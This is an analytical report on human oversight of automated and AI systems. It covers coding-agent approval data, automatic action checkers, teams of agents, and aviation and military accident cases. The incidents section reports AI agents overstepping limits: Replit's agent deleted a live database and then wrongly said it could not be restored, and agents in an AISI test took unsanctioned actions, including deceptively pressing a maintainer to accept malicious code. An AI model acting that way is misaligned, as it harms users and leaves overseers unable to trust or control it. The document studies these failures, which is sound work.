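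An earthquake would be a harder test because it could block roads and cut the wireless links to the assistants at once. Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. One late ambulance is a small harm compared with the 55 serious crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided, but a fleet that blocked hundreds of streets after an earthquake could undo much of that benefit in a night. Regulators could check part of this in advance by having every car in a city send a test request at the same time and measuring how long the last one waits for an answer.

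## Usage data and incidents from AI agents

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software for their users. Website bugs are rarely fatal, so this evidence applies only indirectly to hospitals and aircraft. It is still relevant because the same kind of model could run the dosing adviser in the opening example, and millions of coding sessions show how people respond when an agent repeatedly asks for permission.

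### How much autonomy users give

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change unless they had switched on automatic approval. Asking for approval in this way corresponds to level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits differ with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
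| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, they have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and closer to the "observer" on the scale of user roles for agents, though they can still correct the agent as well as stop it. This conclusion is plausible, but the two averages could come from different people. The "experienced" figure for automatic approval also comes from people with about 750 sessions who had all signed up within the previous five months. They had averaged about five sessions a day, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

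Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32% of them, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, such users inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If Bainbridge was right that attention fades after half an hour, few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

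Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. However, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which partly made up for the drop in human involvement. Among the other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions, or 8,000 in every million, appeared irreversible.

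### Trust or inattention

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may approve so many because the agent is nearly always right, or because they have stopped reading the requests. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those ten and 20 others that are merely unwanted has approved 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 at random has approved the same share, but has only about a one in four chance of stopping even one of the dangerous ten.

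To tell them apart, a company would need to know how often users refuse requests known to be dangerous. It could also check whether users spend longer on complicated requests and how often they later undo something they approved. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and unwanted plans may be more common than unwanted commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

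Anthropic also reports a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, including about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, a separate model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

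Using the testers alongside the checker would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands the checker missed. If their errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16.

The test probably makes people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers were working on someone else's code with nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline during sessions compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But developers working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the checker.

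In August 2026, Anthropic began making the checker the default in place of manual approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The company considers the checker an improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

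OpenAI made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under the old rules. A second agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked a person in three. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes tricked the reviewing agent into approving actions it should have refused.

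### Fewer and clearer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 approval requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because needless requests use up the attention that dangerous ones require. Restricting an agent is one way to reduce the number of requests. Anthropic cut Claude Code's requests by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

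However, fewer requests do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

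The group with rules blocked 40% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that judged every action. The rules themselves allowed few of these actions without asking. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, while the other group approved 40%. Fatigue cannot explain the difference, because the group with rules saw 11 requests on average instead of 18. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had dealt with the risk. The result needs repeating, since Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

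The content of a request matters too, because an action can look harmless on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, without mentioning that it built the file from the raw invoices. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed such requests to 80 volunteers, among others that were safe or more obviously wrong:

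| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but extra information clearly helped, although people still approved about one in four unsafe requests with the best display. A user reviewing 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes with the best display and 27 with the worst, so more detailed requests are practical only if there are few of them.

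### The case that oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic about the same problem. (Mitchell also led the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents.) In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users begin to approve by habit. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they would need to detect a mistake.

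Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could carry over to future agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired users' approvals will reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Agents would then get better at winning approval from people who are not paying attention.

The claim about habit fits the test with paid testers. The claim about lost skill has less support. Much of its evidence comes from other activities, such as students writing essays with a chatbot, and the drop in detection among Polish colonoscopists has other possible explanations. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that people can judge a search engine's results before acting on them, while an agent acts without waiting for that judgment. That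 is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

The paper proposes many remedies but tests none of them. Other researchers have tested some, mostly in different settings:

| Remedy | For whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make users think: record a view before seeing the agent's, choose when to see its output, answer a probing question, verify risky steps | Developers | Physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did no better when it failed |
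| Save attention: limit what the agent may do unasked, group related actions for review, check automatically, improve displays | Developers | Automatic checks did well in the companies' own tests; better displays helped in Hossain and colleagues' experiment; users' own rules did not in Yan's |
| Monitor reviewers: track their speed and refusals, plant errors, audit past decisions | Both | Planted errors reveal inattention, but the coding test did not try to correct it |
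| Train reviewers: practise without AI, learn to question its output, notice fatigue | Deployers | Trained physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice |
| Limit workload: breaks, rotation, shifts | Deployers | Common in other jobs, but none of the agent experiments here tested them |
| Design roles: choose competent reviewers who gain nothing from approving, and reward careful checking | Deployers | Tested only on teams of AI agents, in a different form |

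Mitchell and colleagues would combine several of these, and they warn that monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse. They and Anthropic agree that approving every action is poor oversight, but Anthropic has handed most approvals to software, while Mitchell and colleagues want to give the person more support. Anthropic has the better evidence on routine commands. But its approach gives people less practice for the rare, consequential decisions that still reach them, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

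### Teams of agents

If people cannot check everything, agents might check each other. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that this can fail for reasons familiar from human organisations. They asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating that many sick patients would cost at least $1,445 on average. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

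Programs by ordinary teams missed more sick patients. Averaged across five models, the other arrangements caught this much more sepsis than an ordinary team did:

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 percentage points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
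| Team with both a document and a lead | 32 points |

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Telling all eight coders that each was responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, so they discovered less often that it was sending sick people home. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviors, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This does not prove that diffusion of responsibility was the cause, because a more cautious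 agent might both test more and choose to treat more patients.

The gap also varied unpredictably between models and tasks. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, a team's catch rate was 59 points lower than a single agent's, but with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A hospital could not assume that a team of agents is safe because a single agent is, or because the team did well on another task. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

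### Incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live production database. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the failure and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

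Lemkin's instruction was only a request, so the agent could still delete the data. Replit's remedy restricted the agent's access, and an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. Requiring approval would also have worked, but only if software outside the agent had enforced it and Lemkin had read the approval request.

Anthropic's internal log includes similar incidents with its own agents. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user intended. Such actions are hard for an approver to catch because they are related to something the approver did ask for.

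*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request contained too little information for the user to judge it. These figures do not show that automatic approval is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind went well. If 80% of all sessions used automatic approval, about 84 of the 105 cases would involve it even if it added no risk.

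The most serious incident happened during a safety test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well agents could solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

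Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because the filters were off, some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left online. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

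Restriction worked where AISI had applied it, since no agent broke out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems. But AISI had given agents internet access to download tools, and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Nobody was approving the agents' actions as they happened. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

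The maintainer's refusal is the best example here of human review preventing harm, but the conditions for review were unusually good. The maintainer knew the project, had not asked for the agent's help and gained nothing by accepting the code, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for reviewers. A user waiting for an agent to finish a job is much less well placed to review its work. One refusal also doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such an attempt, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

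### Who holds the data

Outsiders cannot check most of the usage figures, because the companies that sell the agents hold the data and decide what to publish. Anthropic, for instance, reports that among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automatic checker. Users chose which mode to use and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make the checker look better than it is.

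Outside researchers have begun to get more access to usage data. In spring 2026, three research groups designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, and Anthropic (2026) says they may publish their results even if these embarrass the company. But the researchers saw only totals, and the company could review their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse its models.

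The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's study of experienced users covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Six months later, both the default and the models had changed. To keep the figures useful for longer, the companies would have to publish the same few measures for each new version, such as the share of planted errors that users catch and the number of serious incidents per million actions. They would need a rate because a raw count of incidents doesn't account for how much the agents were used.

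## Accident investigations in aviation and military systems

Accident investigators reconstruct one disaster at a time, often second by second, from flight recorders, radar data and interviews. They do not calculate rates, but their reports give more detail than any other kind of evidence about who could act, what they knew and how long they had. None of the aircraft systems below used machine learning, but their designers had to decide, as the designers of AI systems do, whether the person or the machine would have final authority.

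### Software that kept pushing the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air too steeply. A sensor on each side of the nose measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

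On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The software pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The captain could counter it with a switch on his control column, but it started again five seconds after he let go. He countered it more than 20 times in about six minutes, then handed the controls to the first officer, who corrected less each time. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

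The pilots formally had final authority, because two switches in the cockpit cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the false reading also set off several other warnings that pointed to different problems. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and begin to respond within about three seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 report, including the assumption about how pilots would respond, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information and mistakes in maintenance.

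The Ethiopian crew had more guidance, because Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had by then told airlines to use the two switches. The crew used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't manually turn the wheel that moves the tail. The flight data suggest that they then switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS and the false reading. The American and French agencies accepted that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance, such as leaving the engines near take-off power.

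Between the two crashes, the FAA predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly. Relying on crews to correct the fault was therefore a larger problem than any one crew's mistakes, because a safeguard that depends on a person succeeding almost every time will still fail often in a fleet of thousands.

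Boeing mostly fixed the problem by reducing the authority of the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if their readings disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

### Patriot batteries in a crowded sky

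The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. It can fire by itself unless an operator stops it, or wait for an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

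The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery lacked the communications equipment that would have shown its crew more of the airspace, and the crew had trained to react fast and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

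Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this is right, a person made the last decision before the launch without realising it.

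The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It found that crews operated the system largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions past some 60 batteries. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

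Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, almost all of them successfully. Counting the two aircraft, nearly one in five targets was friendly, even though errors were extremely rare per observation. This is a simple form of distribution shift, since the same software could have had a far smaller share of friendly targets in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft.

The board recommended involving operators more. That might have saved White, but the Tornado's crew died after operators had considered the software's warning and accepted it. Those operators needed a working identification signal or a link to someone with a better view. People also make this kind of mistake without automatic weapons. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

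### Four minutes to diagnose a stall

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and then stalled, its wings meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

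The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. If the crew had kept the nose angle and engine thrust roughly unchanged, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires, the flight would almost certainly have continued. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never realized the plane had stalled. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

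The aircraft also no longer behaved as the pilots were used to. An Airbus A330 normally prevents its pilots from stalling it, but that protection depends on airspeed readings, so it disappeared along with the autopilot. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Later, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, and it stopped when he pulled up again.

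Bainbridge had predicted much of this in 1983: a rare failure, an operator with little recent practice and a machine in an unusual condition. The crew had far more time than the drivers in the handover experiments, who needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily. But the crew didn't understand what was happening, and a few more minutes would have helped only if something had corrected them. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't recognise the stall either.

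The BEA also looked at more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbuses lost their airspeed readings in cruise. All landed safely, even though some crews had not followed the procedure closely, so this handover usually worked.

### Opposite orders over Lake Constance

In the 2002 Überlingen collision, on the border of Germany and Switzerland, an air traffic controller and an automatic cockpit system gave the same crew opposite orders. Airliners carry this system, called TCAS, to detect nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate by radio and order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

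On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. The German investigators' report gives this sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
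| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy with another flight |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed their collision avoidance system (TCAS) while the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do, because its instructions were not transmitted to the ground. He was also working two desks alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual warning on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. The investigators concluded in 2004 that he had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the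 TCAS instruction. They also blamed his employer for tolerating a single controller at night, and international rules and manuals for being incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction to follow.

Since November 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller gives the opposite instruction. TCAS gets priority because the units on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions and use more recent data than the controller's radar provides. These advantages justify giving it priority in a decision that must be made in half a minute, but they wouldn't justify letting it plan the whole route. Having a rule matters as much as which side it favors. Even a rule that always favored the controller would have been safer than leaving each crew to decide, provided that the controller gave orders to both crews.

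### A machine that overrides the pilot and is usually right

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and later added it to the F-35. It is a working example of the runtime assurance described earlier. Software continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

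The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. This order explains why the system waits until the last moment. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, but in tests they seldom left themselves less than about a second and a half to avoid the ground, or about 375 metres at 250 metres per second. A system that acts only when less time remains will rarely interrupt a pilot who is in control. Acting five seconds earlier would leave more room for error, but it would also disrupt ordinary training flights, and pilots would probably switch the system off.

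Both MCAS and Auto GCAS can move an aircraft against the pilot's wishes, but their designs differ in almost every other way:

| | Original MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One sensor reports a steep angle | The predicted escape path reaches the ground |
| Duration | Up to ten seconds, repeatedly | One recovery, then control returns |
| How the pilot stops it | Identify the fault, then cut the motor's power | Use a switch on the stick |
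| What pilots knew about it | Nothing, before the first crash | Taught as part of flying the jet |

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop the system, has credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

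Counting a recovery as a save requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. An unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground would almost certainly have crashed, but a disoriented one might have pulled up in time. A full assessment would also count unnecessary recoveries and crashes that happened despite the system. Still, according to NASA, hitting the ground under control used to cause about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, so the benefit would be large even if the count of saves were somewhat too high. The task is also unusually suitable for a machine because the ground does not move and pilots almost never intend to hit it.

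### The school in Minab

No official inquiry into the military use of AI in 2026 is public, so accounts depend largely on unnamed officials. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. There is no final count, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

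Several sources support some of the facts. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the whole compound as military. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators regard the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejects the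 mission's findings and has not accepted responsibility for the strike.

AI's contribution is disputed. The military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, finds the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes ways to do it, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. With its help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

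According to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg report, officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven. Some expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. It has since added features that look for such inconsistencies and have reportedly caught some. The new features suggest that a useful check was possible and that nobody had made sure it existed, though they do not prove that the old version malfunctioned.

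Other officials blame people. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, which ran the strikes, set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones.

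These accounts are compatible, since old data made the school look like a base and a fast process left little time to discover the mistake. It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught it. A reviewer with only the same database would have approved the target even after an hour. But the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so someone with time and a duty to look for civilians could have found it. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under an earlier policy, according to Lawfare, but Torpey reports that fewer than 20 remained across the department and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. None of them reviewed the site before the launch.

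The role of Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Dario Amodei does not know what part, if any, Claude played in this strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision, which is probably true, but a person can approve a target without any means of checking it.

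The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon publish the results, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, Torpey reported that the Pentagon had still not released them, although officials said the report had been nearly finished for months. Until the findings appear, the claim that over-reliance on Maven contributed to the strike is plausible but rests on anonymous testimony.

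### The Chinese ship

In the second case, a person caught the mistake in time. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report that spring had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it. The account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

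*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review showed the cargo was something else. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

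The retellings differ on who misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times says it was the analyst, while Feng says it was the chatbot. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that the public account does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. It quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

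If the account is right, the people who planned the boarding may not have known that they were relying on AI, because the finished intelligence report they had looked like a colleague's work. Training those officers to be sceptical of chatbots would have achieved little unless the report was labelled as relying on AI. The review seems to have succeeded because somebody examined the cargo again, and intercepting a ship leaves more time for that than working through a list of 1,000 targets.

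### What case reports leave out

A single investigation can prove that something is possible and explain how it happened. The Überlingen collision alone was enough to show that crews must know whose order to follow. But investigators mostly study disasters, so their reports cannot show how often a person or a machine makes things worse.

Suppose an automatic system fails on 1,000 flights, and the crews save 990 of them. The accident files will contain ten reports of crews failing to save the aircraft and perhaps none about the other 990 flights. Anyone who read only those files would conclude that pilots are useless as a backup. The same selection can make machines look bad, since a collision that TCAS prevents seldom leads to a long public report.

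The day before the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta. They reported only some of what had happened, engineers did not find the cause, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. An investigation of that successful flight might have prevented the crash.

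Keating recounts another case in which a person averted a possible disaster. In 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. The public learned of his decision only years later. Nobody knows how many other officers have made such a decision, or how many would have made the opposite one in Petrov's place, so while the case is good evidence that a person can stop a machine's error, it does little to show that people usually do.

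Some systems record avoided accidents. F-16s record what their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does, and pilots and controllers have sent accounts of near misses to NASA's confidential reporting scheme since 1976. Reporting to NASA is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

Investigators also know the outcome when they judge the decisions that led to it. In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in real cases, varying only whether the patient's injury was described as temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The analyst's note about Minab now looks like an obvious warning. To judge whether someone should have found it, we would need to know how many similar notes the system held and how many of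 them were wrong.

Flight recorders reduce this problem by preserving what the instruments showed at each moment. Military targeting may have no equivalent. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official praised AI for helping to find the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*. When Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, asked whether AI had caused an error in one strike that month, a spokesperson referred to an internal investigation. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) proposes that automated aircraft record the information they received, the alternatives they evaluated and every handover. The same record for each target would let an inquiry establish what Maven had recommended and what its users had checked. It would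 also let the military count the targets that people rejected, which it would need to do to work out how often human review prevents a mistake.
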